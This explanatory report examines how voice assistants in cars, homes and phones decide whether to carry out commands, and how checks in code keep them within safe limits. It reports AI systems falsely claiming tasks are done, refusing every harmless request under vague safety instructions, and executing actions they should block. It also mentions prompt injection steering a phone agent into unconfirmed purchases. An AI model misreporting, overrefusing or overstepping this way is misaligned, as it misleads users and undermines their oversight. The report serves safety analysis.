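Each scenario specifies the command, the vehicle state, the available tools, the speaker's role (driver, passenger, child or unknown), whether the car has verified the speaker's identity, and whether the command may be a recording. The model returns one decision. Afroze and colleagues call the share of decisions that match their own labels "alignment". A false execute is when a model approves immediate execution in one of the 161 scenarios that call for a different decision.

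| Model | Alignment | False executes (of 161) | Permitted requests refused (of 41) | Confirmation cases right (of 20) | Manual-control cases right (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.1% | 6 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.4% | 22 | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 2 | 2 | 16 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 88.1% | 2 | 0 | 19 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 89.1% | 3 | 0 | 19 | 16 |

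The two Llama models are small enough to run on an ordinary graphics card, so they might suit a car without an internet connection. The other three run on their makers' servers, and developers use them through an API, an interface for other programs. The differences in alignment among those three are small enough that they could be due to chance.

Alignment and safety don't always improve together. The larger Llama model got far more decisions right than the smaller one, but it approved 22 actions it should have stopped. The smaller one made only six such errors, partly because it refused too often, blocking many actions it should have allowed.

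All three server models recognised all 16 emergencies, which is encouraging, but a model that missed one emergency in six would still recognise all 16 about 5% of the time. The two or three false executes correspond to rates of 1.2% to 1.9%, but with counts this small, the true rate on scenarios of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from well under 1% to about 5%. These rates don't apply to everyday driving, because the test concentrates on difficult cases and drivers mostly ask for music or directions. The count also treats all false executes alike, whether the model turns off lane assist on a motorway or harmlessly skips a confirmation.

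The test conditions favoured the models, which received the rules that Afroze and colleagues had used to label the scenarios. The researchers wrote the rules, assigned the labels and revised both after a pilot run, without using independent raters. A high score therefore means that a model applies these rules well, but someone else might reasonably write different ones. The models also received a correct transcript and the speaker's correct role. A car that can't tell voices apart, such as BMW's iX3, couldn't supply the role "child".

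### What safety advice did to a small model

Makers exert much of their influence over a language model through written instructions. Afroze and colleagues tested how much these instructions matter by giving Llama 3.2 3B the same scenarios with three different sets of instructions.

| Instructions | Alignment | False executes (of 161) | Permitted requests refused (of 41) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the list of decisions and the answer format | 29.2% | 3 | 37 |
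| The list plus general advice about vehicle safety | 28.2% | 0 | 41 |
| The list plus detailed rules for each decision | 40.1% | 6 | 17 |

When its instructions gave general safety advice, the model never wrongly carried out a command, but it also refused every permitted request, including harmless ones such as setting the temperature. It scored 28.2%, the same as a program that always refuses, because 57 of the 202 scenarios call for a refusal. A manufacturer that looked only at how often the model wrongly carried out commands would have picked these instructions as the safest and shipped an assistant that refuses everything.

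The detailed rules made the assistant much more useful, but it again carried out commands it should not have. This comparison covers only one small model, and a stronger one might make better use of general advice.

### A simple interlock

Even the best model in the test approved three actions that it should have stopped, although its instructions contained the rules. Afroze and colleagues conclude that separate software has to check permissions and the vehicle state before the car acts on a command. For door locks, that software can be a short rule that makes the lock controller ignore any instruction to unlock while the car is travelling faster than 5 km/h.

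This interlock contains no language model, so it gives the same result every time. An engineer can test it on a bench. It also keeps working when an over-the-air update replaces the language model, provided the update doesn't change the lock controller.

The check has to apply to the lock itself, not to the wording of the command. Otherwise a passenger could get around it with "let Anna out", or with a saved routine called "we're here" that unlocks the car. Ismail relays that some cars had this problem with the headlights, blocking the direct order but obeying one for all the lights. The check should also read the speed from the car's sensors, since the description the model receives may be out of date.

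Adding a voice assistant to a car can weaken protections the car already has. Volvo's child lock disables the window controls as well as the rear doors. If a carmaker built such a lock into the buttons and later added a voice assistant, a child who couldn't use the button could ask the assistant to open the window. A lock built into the window motor's controller would block both the button and the spoken request.

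*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of what such checks achieve. It studies a simulated airline customer-service agent whose instructions contain the airline's rules. The agent's booking tools carry out any properly formed call, even one the rules forbid, much as the Z20's light controller did. In 78% of the failures, the booking ended up wrong and no tool reported an error.

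Reddy and colleagues then added four small checks in ordinary code. Before the agent changes a booking, each check reads the current record and either allows the call or blocks it and returns a reason. With GPT-4o mini, a small and fairly old model, the success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat with three times as many runs produced nearly the same gain. The share of tasks solved in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%.

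In one task, a customer lies to get a cancellation that the rules don't allow. The agent handled it correctly in all 16 runs with the checks, and in at most one of 16 without them. A customer can mislead a model about a booking, but the check uses the booking record and ignores the conversation. Similarly, a driver's insistence that the car is parked would have no effect on a lock controller that reads the wheel sensors.

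The gain from extra checks depends on the tools having no checks of their own. In a retail version of the test, the tools already rejected forbidden calls, and the extra checks brought no improvement. With the newer GPT-5.2, the airline checks raised success by 10.4 points, but that result is less certain because Reddy and colleagues haven't repeated it.

### Checking the state that an action would produce

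A one-line interlock works when a single action is dangerous in a single state. But two actions that are harmless separately, such as opening the windows and switching on the air conditioning, can have an unwanted result together. AgentGuardUtil, a system presented in August 2026 by Bouchekir and colleagues at the Munich research institute fortiss, works out such consequences before the simulated car in CAR-bench carries out any action.

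In one design, a language model drafts the tool calls and the reply, and a checker reviews the draft before anything reaches the car or the driver. For example, the checker could enforce CAR-bench's rule that any window open more than 20% must be closed when the air conditioning is switched on.

At the start of a conversation, a language model translates the written policy into rules that code can run, and the system stores them for later use. The air-conditioning rule then has these parts:

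| Part of the rule | Content |
|---|---|
| Trigger | `set_air_conditioning` |
| What to read | `get_vehicle_window_positions` |
| Which values | Every field that gives the position of a window |
| Condition | Greater than 20 |
| Action owed | `open_close_window(that window, 0)` |

When the driver asks for air conditioning, the model drafts `set_air_conditioning(on)`. If the model hasn't read the window positions yet, the checker holds the draft until it has. In this case, the driver's window is 25% open, the passenger's is 100% open, and the two rear windows are 0% and 10% open.

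The checker then calculates what state the draft would leave the car in. Switching on the air conditioning doesn't move the windows, so their positions stay at 25, 100, 0 and 10. Two are above the threshold of 20, so the model must close the driver's and passenger's windows. The checker would drop either action if the model had already taken it or included it in the draft, but here both remain.

The checker returns the draft to the model with both missing calls written out and the evidence for them, for example that the driver's window is at 25 and the limit is 20. After the model adds the calls, the checker recalculates the window positions as 0, 0, 0 and 10, finds nothing missing and releases the draft. The checker would also have flagged a draft that closed all four windows, because the rule doesn't cover a window at 10.

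Because the checker works with the calculated state, it can also catch a violation that the draft would create. Suppose the windows are closed and the model drafts two calls, one to switch on the air conditioning and one to open every window halfway. AgentGuardUtil sets all four windows to 50 in its calculation and requests a call to close them. A check of only the current positions would miss the violation.

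Twenty-five smaller checks accompany this calculation. One rejects any identifier, such as the code for a charging station, that didn't appear in an earlier tool result, so the model can only copy codes from those results. Another checks that the model asked and the driver said "yes" before any action that needs the driver's consent. A second language model reviews doubtful findings and can confirm or discard them, but it can't add its own or overrule a finding that code has established.

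### A modest gain at a high price

In the CAR-bench competition, AgentGuardUtil solved 16 of the 30 hidden tasks (53.3%) in all three attempts (Pass^3), and the organisers' baseline solved 15 (50.0%). AgentGuardUtil solved 80.0% of the tasks in at least one attempt (Pass@3), against 66.7% for the baseline. Some or all of the difference may come from the model rather than the checker, because AgentGuardUtil used Claude Opus 4.8 and the baseline used GPT-5.6 Sol.

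An attempt used 362,000 tokens, compared with 82,000 for the baseline, and a turn in the conversation took 19.2 seconds instead of 3.2. A car at 100 km/h travels more than half a kilometre in 19 seconds. A driver might wait that long for a new route but not for the air conditioning to come on.

Bouchekir and colleagues say the gain in Pass^3 was small because the model still writes a different draft each time and the checks don't intervene where no rule applies. The results by task type fit this explanation. AgentGuardUtil solved all ten tasks with a missing function or missing information at least once, and seven of them every time. Code can settle the questions in those tasks, such as whether an earlier result contained an identifier. On ambiguous requests, where code can check that the assistant asked a question but not whether it should have, AgentGuardUtil solved only four of ten tasks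 every time.

AgentGuardUtil also falls short of an interlock because it can release a result that hasn't passed its checks. In the published algorithm, if a draft still breaks a rule when the revision limit is reached, the model gets one more try, and the result goes out unchecked. A check that crashes also has no effect on the draft. These choices are sensible in a competition, where a blocked answer scores nothing. In a car, a lock controller behind the checker should still have final control over whether a command is carried out.

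The language model that translates the policy could also make a mistake. If it turned "more than 20%" into "20% or more", the checker would close a window at exactly 20% every time. AgentGuardUtil tests whether the resulting tool call is valid, which wouldn't reveal the mistake. But a carmaker can translate its policy once at the factory, instead of in the car, and have an engineer read the result.

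### Putting the rules inside the tools

*Policy as Code* (Matveev, September 2026) builds the rules that known facts can decide into the tools themselves, which avoids most of the back-and-forth over correcting drafts. The window function, for example, checks the air conditioning itself. The model still decides whatever depends on the driver, such as whether "make it brighter" refers to the cabin or the road.

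The tools also handle confirmations. If a request needs the driver's consent, the code stores the exact call, with all its values, and runs it when the driver says yes, so the model cannot change the action between the question and the answer. The code also adds required information to the reply if the model has left it out, for example that a route has a toll road or that two zones of the cabin now differ by more than 3 degrees.

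On the hidden tasks, this system's Pass^3 with gpt-oss-120b was 60.0%, against 13.3% for the baseline, and it used about 113,000 tokens per attempt instead of 141,000. Matveev changed several things at once, including the way the model calls tools, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the rules. With GPT-5.5 the system also scored 60.0%, which was only two of 30 tasks above AgentGuardUtil in the same track, but the difference in cost was large. Putting rules that code can decide into the tools looks like the better design for a car.

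According to Matveev, some of the remaining failures occur because the model picks an action that looks valid but is wrong. If a driver asks the assistant to open the passenger's window and it opens the driver's, it may not have broken any rule. Keeping an assistant within its authorized limits therefore doesn't ensure that it does what the user wanted.

### Cases that nobody foresaw

Engineers write rules for situations they have thought of. According to Gasgoo, a car's voice system would carry out a command to turn off the headlights while driving if nobody had blocked that command. AgentGuardUtil has the same weakness, since it does not flag a draft that no rule covers.

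Makers can reduce this problem by blocking all voice control on the road except for functions on an approved list. If they leave a function off that list by mistake, the driver has to press a button for it until the next update. With a list of prohibited functions, the same mistake could let a voice command turn off the lights while the car is moving.

Engineers also have fewer cases to consider than the variety of speech suggests. CAR-bench's simulated car has 27 tools that perform actions. With seven vehicle states, such as parked, reversing and highway speed, that makes 189 combinations, which a small team could go through in a few days. Checking is harder when two actions interact, as the windows and the air conditioning do. The 27 tools form 351 pairs, which makes 2,457 combinations across the seven states. Engineers will miss some of these, even before counting the different values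 each tool can be given.

Some rules are also hard to write as code. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theoretical paper, notes that the classical account of such checks has problems when the judgement that an action breaks a rule may be wrong, or when the action can't be reversed. A rule against unlocking the car above 5 km/h needs only one number from a sensor, but a rule against sending messages that would embarrass the driver needs a judgement, perhaps from another language model, and the message can't be unsent if that judgement is wrong.

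Unforeseen cases can make a strict rule dangerous too. If a car is drifting in floodwater, its wheel sensors may still detect movement, and an interlock that keeps the doors locked while the wheels turn would trap the people inside. This risk is a good reason to give every door a mechanical handle that software can't override, but a much weaker reason to let a language model override the interlock, because the model would also do so when there was no emergency.

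### When strict rules become tiresome

The other common complaint is that rules make a product annoying. In the airline test, Reddy and colleagues compared every blocked call with the correct solution. The cancellation check blocked 161 calls, all correctly, while the baggage check blocked 42 and was wrong about 40 of them. Both checks were short pieces of code that the same people wrote from the same policy, and both gave perfectly repeatable answers.

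A poor check can still be worth having if it prevents serious enough harm. If it makes 40 needless blocks for every two good ones, the harm each good block prevents must be more than 20 times as bad as a needless block. A wrong cabin temperature is not that harmful. An unlocked back door easily exceeds the threshold, since it was counted earlier as an hour of the user's time, against five seconds for a question. But owners would probably stop using voice control for the locks well before the check had prevented a burglary.

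Makers can annoy drivers less by reserving firm rules for functions where drivers lose little. Few drivers will miss being able to switch off the headlights by voice at 100 km/h. CAR-bench also requires the assistant to get the driver's consent before opening a window beyond 25% with the air conditioning on. This rule seems to save only some energy, and the assistant could open the window and mention the air conditioning instead.

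A refusal is less tiresome if it includes a next step for the driver. According to Internet Info Agency, Tesla's system responded to the headlight command by prompting the driver to park first, which is just as safe as saying "I can't do that" and much more helpful.

### Whose instruction counts

Authorization by speaker requires some way of telling speakers apart, and many products have none. *Homebot* (2026), which describes an experimental home assistant, observes that most personal home assistants implicitly assume one main user. Homebot offers speaker recognition as an option. Each member of the household records samples, and a program turns each sample into a long list of numbers that describes the voice. When somebody speaks, the program makes a new list and calculates how closely the two point in the same direction:

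similarity = (**a** · **b**) ÷ (|**a**| × |**b**|)

Here **a** is the stored list and **b** the new one, and a value near 1 means that the voices are very alike. The developers have to choose a threshold for accepting a match. If it is too high, the assistant may not recognise an owner who has a cold, and if it is too low, it may accept the owner's sister. A wrong match matters much more when it opens the front door than when it selects the wrong playlist.

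*Voice Agents* (2026) treats recognising a voice as evidence about the speaker and permission as a separate matter, so even a correct match establishes only who spoke. It argues for a boundary between the component that decides and the component that acts, with the speaker's identity and the scope of the permission passed across it along with the command. Otherwise, the lock controller receives "unlock" with no indication of whether the driver or a six-year-old asked for it.

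Cars can limit who uses which commands, to some extent, without recognising voices. Tesla's *Voice Commands*, a page of the owner's manual, says that passengers can use voice commands once that feature is active, so a setting controls their access. A microphone that can tell the driver's side from the passenger's can help identify who is speaking, though a child can climb into the driver's seat of a parked car. A sensible arrangement would let everyone change the music and the temperature on their own side, and reserve the locks and wipers for the driver. Nobody would be allowed to switch off the headlights at speed, so the car wouldn't need to know who gave that command.

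Deciding whether to carry out a command is more complicated when several people are talking. *MSI-Bench* (Xiong, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on short audio scenes with two or three speakers. In 96 of the English scenes, one person asks for something that another person has the right to decide. If that other person has agreed, the assistant should do exactly what they approved. If they have refused, it should refuse, and if they haven't decided, it should check with them first.

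The best model, GPT Realtime 2.1 at its highest reasoning setting, handled 86.5% of these scenes correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro handled 76.0% correctly, and Qwen3-Omni-30B, the best model with freely available weights, handled 63.5%. When the person in charge had expressed no view, the models with freely available weights treated silence as consent and carried out the request in 28.6% of cases. They did so in 33.3% of cases when given a written transcript that named each speaker, so problems processing the audio weren't the cause. A driver may not respond to a passenger's request about the doors simply because they are busy at a junction.

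This test uses synthetic voices and scripted dialogues. Another language model graded most of the answers, and it agreed with human graders 83% of the time. Real families interrupt each other more, so the scores may well overstate how the models would perform in real homes.

An assistant should not take instructions from a voice on the radio, but it first has to detect that nobody in the car is speaking to it. When Xiong and colleagues stopped a conversation before anyone had addressed the assistant, Gemini 3.1 Pro responded anyway in 21.5% of cases and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 48.2%. In a product, a wake word or a button prevents most such errors, but it doesn't help during longer conversations like those Homebot allows, when the assistant keeps listening for the next sentence.

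*From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (2026), a survey of security risks, describes programs that separate speech meant for the device from background talk, and others that detect cloned or replayed voices. But a real person clearly speaking to the car may still not be allowed to give the command. The survey finds little protection so far that links the source of a sound, the person it was meant for, the speaker's rights and the permitted action.

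Researchers have also shown that outside text, such as an invitation or an e-mail, can steer an assistant's actions. *What Can Be Enforced?* includes this among the complications in its theory. Speaker recognition doesn't prevent it, because the right person did speak to the assistant, perhaps only to ask for the day's appointments. The door interlock still works, because it depends on the car's speed and not on the text the assistant reads.

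## Missing functions and false reports

A clear, permitted command can still be impossible to carry out, for example because the car's sunshade has no motor or the home has no air conditioner. The assistant should recognise this and say so, an ability researchers call limit-awareness. Instead, it may send an instruction to a device that doesn't exist. It may also claim to have done something it hasn't, or misstate a fact that the user then acts on, such as the meaning of a warning light.

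An instruction to a missing device usually does no harm, since no hardware receives it. False reports and misstated facts are more dangerous because the user may have no reason to doubt them.

### "I have closed all the windows"

Suppose it starts to rain, and a driver who is getting out asks the assistant to close the windows. The assistant answers "I have closed all the windows", but one rear window is still open. This can happen in several ways.

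| What went wrong | What would have revealed it |
|---|---|
| The model wrote the reply without issuing a tool call | The record of tool calls |
| The controller rejected the call for the rear windows | The error message it returned |
| The function covers only the front windows | The function's description |
| The controller accepted the call, but the window jammed | A reading of the window's position |

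A false report that a window has closed is worse than an admitted failure. If the assistant had said "The rear left window didn't close", the driver would have pressed the switch and lost a few seconds. Instead, the driver walks away from an open window, and rain may soak the seat or someone may steal a bag.

Users learn from experience how far to trust such reports. Suppose a car's windows fail to close in 2 of every 100 attempts, and the assistant reports success every time. A driver who has heard 50 true reports is unlikely to check the windows after the next one. If the assistant reported 19 of every 20 failures, only about one in 1,000 of its reports of success would be false, even though the windows failed just as often.

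### Requests that a home cannot meet

*HomeBench* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests how models handle invalid instructions, which name a device that the room doesn't have or a function that the device lacks. It uses 100 simulated homes, each with at least 47 devices, and more than 170,000 instructions, which GPT-3.5 put into everyday language. Some instructions concern one device, others several, and mixed ones combine valid and invalid operations.

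The model receives the state and functions of every device. The prompt, which Zhang and colleagues reproduce, explicitly requires it to return an exact command for each possible operation and the code `error_input` for an impossible one.

The table shows the percentage of requests for which the model got every operation right. The first figure in each pair is for instructions alone, and the second is for instructions with four worked examples.

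| Request | Number tested | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, one device | 6,187 | 46.7 / 74.3 | 65.7 / 76.5 | 27.6 / 83.8 | 30.4 / 67.0 |
| Invalid, one device | 6,765 | 79.1 / 87.1 | 83.7 / 84.2 | 45.4 / 88.4 | 0.0 / 14.1 |
| Valid, several devices | 245 | 13.9 / 45.7 | 0.0 / 46.2 | 4.6 / 57.5 | 13.7 / 37.6 |
| Invalid, several devices | 97 | 0.0 / 61.9 | 0.0 / 66.3 | 0.0 / 64.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
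| Mixed, several devices | 4,072 | 2.1 / 23.4 | 1.4 / 28.3 | 0.2 / 38.5 | 0.0 / 0.5 |

GPT-4o's 0% success rate on invalid requests for several devices probably exaggerates the problem. Its F1 score, which gives credit for individual operations, was 55% on the same requests. A model that returned one error code for the whole request, instead of one for each device, would have an F1 score of about 61%. GPT-4o may therefore have recognised many of these requests as impossible but answered in the wrong format. Giving it four examples of the format raised its success rate to 62%.

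GPT-4o also did much better on invalid single-device requests than on valid ones, partly because it rejected requests it could have carried out. It once returned an error when asked to set a bedroom light to 50%, apparently because the light was off. Li and colleagues found such wrong rejections in 28% of the errors they analysed. In 43%, the model missed something in its input, such as the absence of an air purifier in the storage room. About a third involved formatting mistakes, and some answers contained more than one type of error.

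The models tested in HomeBench date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones do well when the list of functions is short. Afroze and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-4o each responded correctly in 26 of the 28 scenarios where the car had no function for the request, while Llama 3.2 3B responded correctly in none. In *SimuHome* (2025), another simulated home, models that reason before answering were far better than others at detecting contradictions in impossible scheduling requests. CAR-bench's hallucination tasks showed that longer conversations remain difficult.

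Newer models also leave out parts of tasks they could do. *SMH-Bench* (2026) sorted the errors of four models in simulated homes. In the interactive tasks, a missing label or automation condition accounted for about 80% of GPT-5.4's errors and 40% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. If an assistant leaves a condition out of a routine and then says the routine is ready, its report is also false.

Ordinary software can catch many impossible commands before they reach a device. *Trail* (2026) gives examples from three small Qwen models in a home with two lights, a thermostat and a lock. One model tried to switch on a bedroom air conditioner that didn't exist, and another set a light's brightness to 150. A program that compares each command with the device list and the permitted values would stop both. But all three models responded to another request with commands that could leave the front door unlocked,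 and the program would allow these because the lock exists and can be unlocked.

### Why a model completes a request it should decline

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students who guess in an exam because a blank answer earns nothing. Three of the four researchers work at OpenAI. Their explanation of hallucination has two parts, one for each stage of training.

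During the first stage, a model learns which text is likely. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage, even if the text contains no errors. This helps explain invented facts, but not the false report about the windows, because the model's input includes the record of tool calls.

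The second part concerns grading, and it applies more directly to assistants. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average. Saying "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing is always at least as good. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and one gave partial credit. Developers choose and tune models partly by their scores on such tests.

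Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deducting *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The average score for guessing is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*),

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points, so a model that is 80% sure should decline.

In April 2026, *Nature* published a later version by the same researchers, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, with an experiment on 4,326 factual questions. Four models answered each question twice and withheld the answer if the two versions disagreed. Calculations from the published scores show that this cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% of questions to 14%, and its right answers from 49% to 42%. A developer who adopted the method would have a more trustworthy model, but it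 would score lower on an ordinary leaderboard.

This shows that accuracy scores reward guessing, but not that they caused the models to guess. A direct test would train the same model under two different grading schemes. The closest evidence comes from HomeBench, for which Li and colleagues further trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 139,000 examples. In 39% of them, the whole request was invalid. The model's success rate on invalid requests for one device rose from zero to more than 80%. A small model can evidently learn to decline if its training rewards declining, but this doesn't show what went wrong in its original training.

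Li and colleagues instead favour the explanation that models lose track of which devices exist when the list is long. That surely accounts for some failures, and such oversights remained common after the extra training. But four worked examples raised Qwen2.5-32B's score on invalid requests for one device from 14% to 69%, even though the list of devices was just as long. Without the examples, the model must still have been able to tell that many of these requests were invalid, but it issued a command anyway.

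Human raters may also contribute. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that people who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones. If so, changing how tests are graded would solve only part of the problem. The effect could be particularly strong for reports about device actions, because a rater who reads "I have closed all the windows" can't see whether they are closed.

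*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a more pessimistic account, based on a proof that every language model will make false statements on some inputs. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that false statements aren't inevitable, because a model can decline to answer when it is uncertain. The proof matters little for a car or a home, because the list of functions is finite and a simple program can look up whether a sunshade has a motor.

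The grading explanation is well supported for factual questions, which the experiments tested, but it is only a plausible guess for false reports of completed actions. HomeBench can't test it for those reports because its prompt asks only for machine instructions, which leaves no room for a model to claim that it has done something.

Telling a model to answer only when it is sure is a limited remedy. When told in the *Nature* experiment that each wrong answer would lose them three or nine points, all four models declined to answer more often but still scored below the zero they would have got by never answering.

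### Apple's notification summaries

A phone can mislead its owner without taking any action. Apple's notification summaries use a language model to condense several notifications from an app into a line or two on the lock screen. They reached British iPhones in December 2024. Within days, a summary under the BBC's name contained the false claim that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare in New York, had shot himself. The BBC had not reported this.

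The summary combined three BBC notifications, and its lines about Syria and South Korea were accurate. A reader who recognised those two stories would have had more reason to believe the third, which was false. The BBC's name also made the false line more credible, although the BBC had neither written nor seen it.

The BBC complained to Apple, and the press freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders called on Apple to withdraw the feature. In early January 2025, another summary of BBC notifications named Luke Littler as world darts champion before he had played the final. Apple first promised an update to make it clearer when software had written the text. Later that month, it suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps in iOS 18.3 and put the remaining summaries in italics.

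Apple brought news summaries back with iOS 26 in September 2025. Users now choose which app categories the phone summarises, and the option for news carries a warning that a summary may change the meaning of a headline. Users can still see the original notifications with a tap.

Labels correct the false impression that the BBC wrote the text, but they don't help a reader find the wrong summary, because true and false summaries have the same italics. A reader can either open every original, which saves no time, or trust every summary and believe the false ones. The choice of categories is more useful because it lets people keep summaries for group chats, where a mistake usually matters less, and turn them off for news. A voice assistant can't use italics, and drivers would soon stop listening to a spoken disclaimer before every answer.

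### Answers from the owner's manual

Car assistants also answer questions such as "What does this light mean?" They commonly use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches the owner's manual for relevant passages and the model writes an answer from them. This should prevent made-up answers, but the search may find the wrong passage or the model may misread the right one. Kalai and colleagues add that when a search finds no clear answer, ordinary grading of models still rewards guessing.

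Giebisch, Friedl and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Factual Benchmarking for In-Car Conversational Systems using Large Language Models*, examined CarExpert, a BMW assistant of this type. They describe three kinds of mistake:

- CarExpert confused two terms, giving the instructions for "standby state" as instructions for "idle state".
- Asked about the "welcome window", a greeting on the car's screen, it explained how to open the side windows with the key.
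- It told the user that the lane change warning light calls for immediate braking or an evasive manoeuvre. The light actually indicates a vehicle in the blind spot or one approaching from behind in the next lane.

Following the advice about the warning light could cause the very collision the driver was trying to avoid.

The study mainly tested whether language models can do the checking. BMW staff wrote questions about the manual, and experts judged 103 of CarExpert's answers. Giebisch and colleagues then compared these judgements with those of five language models. With a simple prompt, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 92% of the time on whether an answer matched the manual, and 90% of the time on whether it addressed the question.

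These figures measure the judge rather than CarExpert. A judge can also reach high agreement with the experts easily when most answers are good. If the experts approved 90 of 100 answers, a judge that approved everything would agree with them 90% of the time and miss every mistake. None of the judging methods correctly handled the three examples above, which include the dangerous advice to brake.

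An answer can also mislead by omitting a warning, even when every sentence is true. A driver who asks how to turn on adaptive cruise control in bad weather may get correct instructions without the warning that dirt or snow can block the sensors. *DeepTest Tool Competition 2026* (Sorokin, Vasilev and Pasini, 2026) describes a contest to find such omissions. Four teams submitted programs that wrote questions for two assistants, one from BMW and one with openly available code. Each program had two hours per test, and a language model judged whether the answer omitted a necessary warning.

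The table gives the share of a manual's warnings that an assistant left out at least once. The ranges cover two manuals, the four programs and a simple baseline that wrote questions about randomly chosen warnings.

| Assistant | With GPT-4o mini | With GPT-5-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| BMW's assistant | 34–60% | 18–33% |
| Open-source assistant | 39–64% | 45–64% |

The newer model clearly helped BMW's assistant but not the other one, so the search and the instructions around a model also matter. The programs were looking for failures, and drivers would see them less often. Still, about one in five of the baseline's questions to BMW's assistant with GPT-5-Chat produced an answer without the warning. Those questions were fairly ordinary, such as how to install a child seat when the backrest is tilted.

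The judge had an F1 score of 0.82 on human-checked answers, so some of the omissions it counted were probably not real. People can also disagree about which warnings are necessary, and hearing every warning in the manual would be exhausting.

A maker can reduce omissions by storing each important warning with the instructions it belongs to. Software, rather than the model, then adds the warning whenever the assistant gives those instructions. For warning lights, the assistant could read out the manual's own sentence instead of writing a new one. This would sound stiffer, and a search of the manual could still return the sentence for the wrong light.

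### Reading the device before answering

The best way to prevent false reports about actions is to read the device's state after the action and base the reply on that reading. When a driver asks for all the windows to be closed, the software sends the command, waits for the windows to stop moving and reads their positions. If the positions are 0, 0, 0 and 35% open, the software compares them with the requested 0% and finds that one window is still partly open.

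A model that receives the four window positions and writes its own reply can still produce "I have closed all the windows". A program can instead fill in a prepared sentence: "Three windows are closed. The rear left window is still 35% open." Prepared sentences are less natural, and writing them for every function takes work, so a maker might use them for windows, locks, ovens and payments and let the model write its own replies about music. The maker could also let the model write the reply and have software compare any claim of completion with the record, as AgentGuardUtil does.

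Reading the device's state takes time, especially if the language model has to request it in a separate step. *SimuHome* recorded delays of up to 30 seconds with GPT-4.1, which is too slow for a light switch. Conventional software can do the reading and comparison in a fraction of a second once the device has finished moving.

Some results, such as a warm room, take too long for the assistant to wait for before it replies. The thermostat can confirm its new target immediately, so the assistant should say "I've set the heating to 21 degrees" and not claim that the room is warm.

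The reported state can also be wrong. Some devices report the last command they received instead of measuring anything, so a blind with a broken cord may still report that it is down. Even a working sensor measures only one thing, so a smart lock may detect that its bolt is extended while the door stands ajar. The assistant could accurately say that the bolt is out, but it would need a second sensor on the door frame to confirm that the front door is locked.

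## What the user can oversee: approving, watching and undoing

Oversight means that a person can catch and correct what the assistant does. To do this, the user has to notice the action, understand its effect, have time to respond, and have a way to stop or reverse it. For example, an accurate report that a door's bolt is out helps only if somebody is still close enough to check the door.

The user can correct the assistant only when all four conditions hold. If each held independently in 84% of cases, all four would hold in only about half (0.84 to the fourth power is about 0.5). A phone that describes every step in plain language still gives the user no control over an order if its stop button takes effect after the order has been sent.

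Makers can let the user approve an action before the assistant takes it, watch it as it happens, or review and undo it afterwards.

### A thermostat, a door, a message and a purchase

| Action | Approving before | Watching during | Reviewing and undoing after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heating from 19 to 22 degrees | Works, but the question is more trouble than most mistakes | Little to watch, since the setting changes at once | Works well if the new setting stays visible |
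| Unlocking the back door | Works if the question names the door | The bolt has moved before anyone can react | The user can relock it, but somebody may have come in |
| Sending a message | Works if the user sees the recipient and the text | Useful while the assistant writes, too late once it sends | The recipient may already have read it |
| Buying something | Works if the user sees the item, total and address | Useful while the agent fills the cart | Depends on the shop and on how soon the user notices |

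Watching is of little use for the thermostat and the door because a single tool call finishes almost immediately. It suits tasks with a long series of harmless steps before a consequential one, such as online shopping.

"Undo" can also mean either cancelling an action before it takes effect or reversing it afterwards. Gmail's "undo send" holds an e-mail back for up to 30 seconds, so nobody receives it if the user cancels in time. Apple lets users unsend an iMessage for up to two minutes after it has gone out, but the recipient may already have read it. The delay protects the user better, but would be annoying in a quick exchange of messages.

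### What Google's and Samsung's phones show

Phone agents give users the most to oversee, because one request can lead to dozens of taps. On 25 February 2026, Google announced a phone agent that uses Gemini, first for the Pixel 10 and Samsung's Galaxy S26 in the United States and Korea (*Let Gemini handle your multi-step daily tasks on Android*). In Samsung's example, a user who is running late asks for a taxi, and Gemini opens the app and prepares the ride for the user to approve.

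According to Google's help page *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*, Gemini may first ask for missing details and present a plan, which the user can change. It then operates the app in a virtual phone environment, in effect a hidden second screen. Tapping "View progress" opens a small view of that screen, where 9to5Google found running descriptions such as "Setting the pickup time". The user can press "Stop task", or press "Take control" and finish by hand.

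Gemini may hand the task over to the user when it reaches a password, payment details, a sign-in, a new account or the end of a transaction. For some other actions, such as messaging a driver or changing a delivery address, it "aims to" ask for confirmation and then continues by itself. Handing over is the stronger safeguard because the user sees the price and address on the shop's own screen and doesn't have to rely on a model's summary of them.

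But Google describes how Gemini is meant to behave without describing a mechanism that enforces that behavior. The same page lists mistakes Gemini might make, including completing a purchase without permission, putting the wrong quantity in the cart, and announcing that a task is done when it isn't. Google also warns of prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in an app or website steer the agent, for example into placing an order without the usual confirmation.

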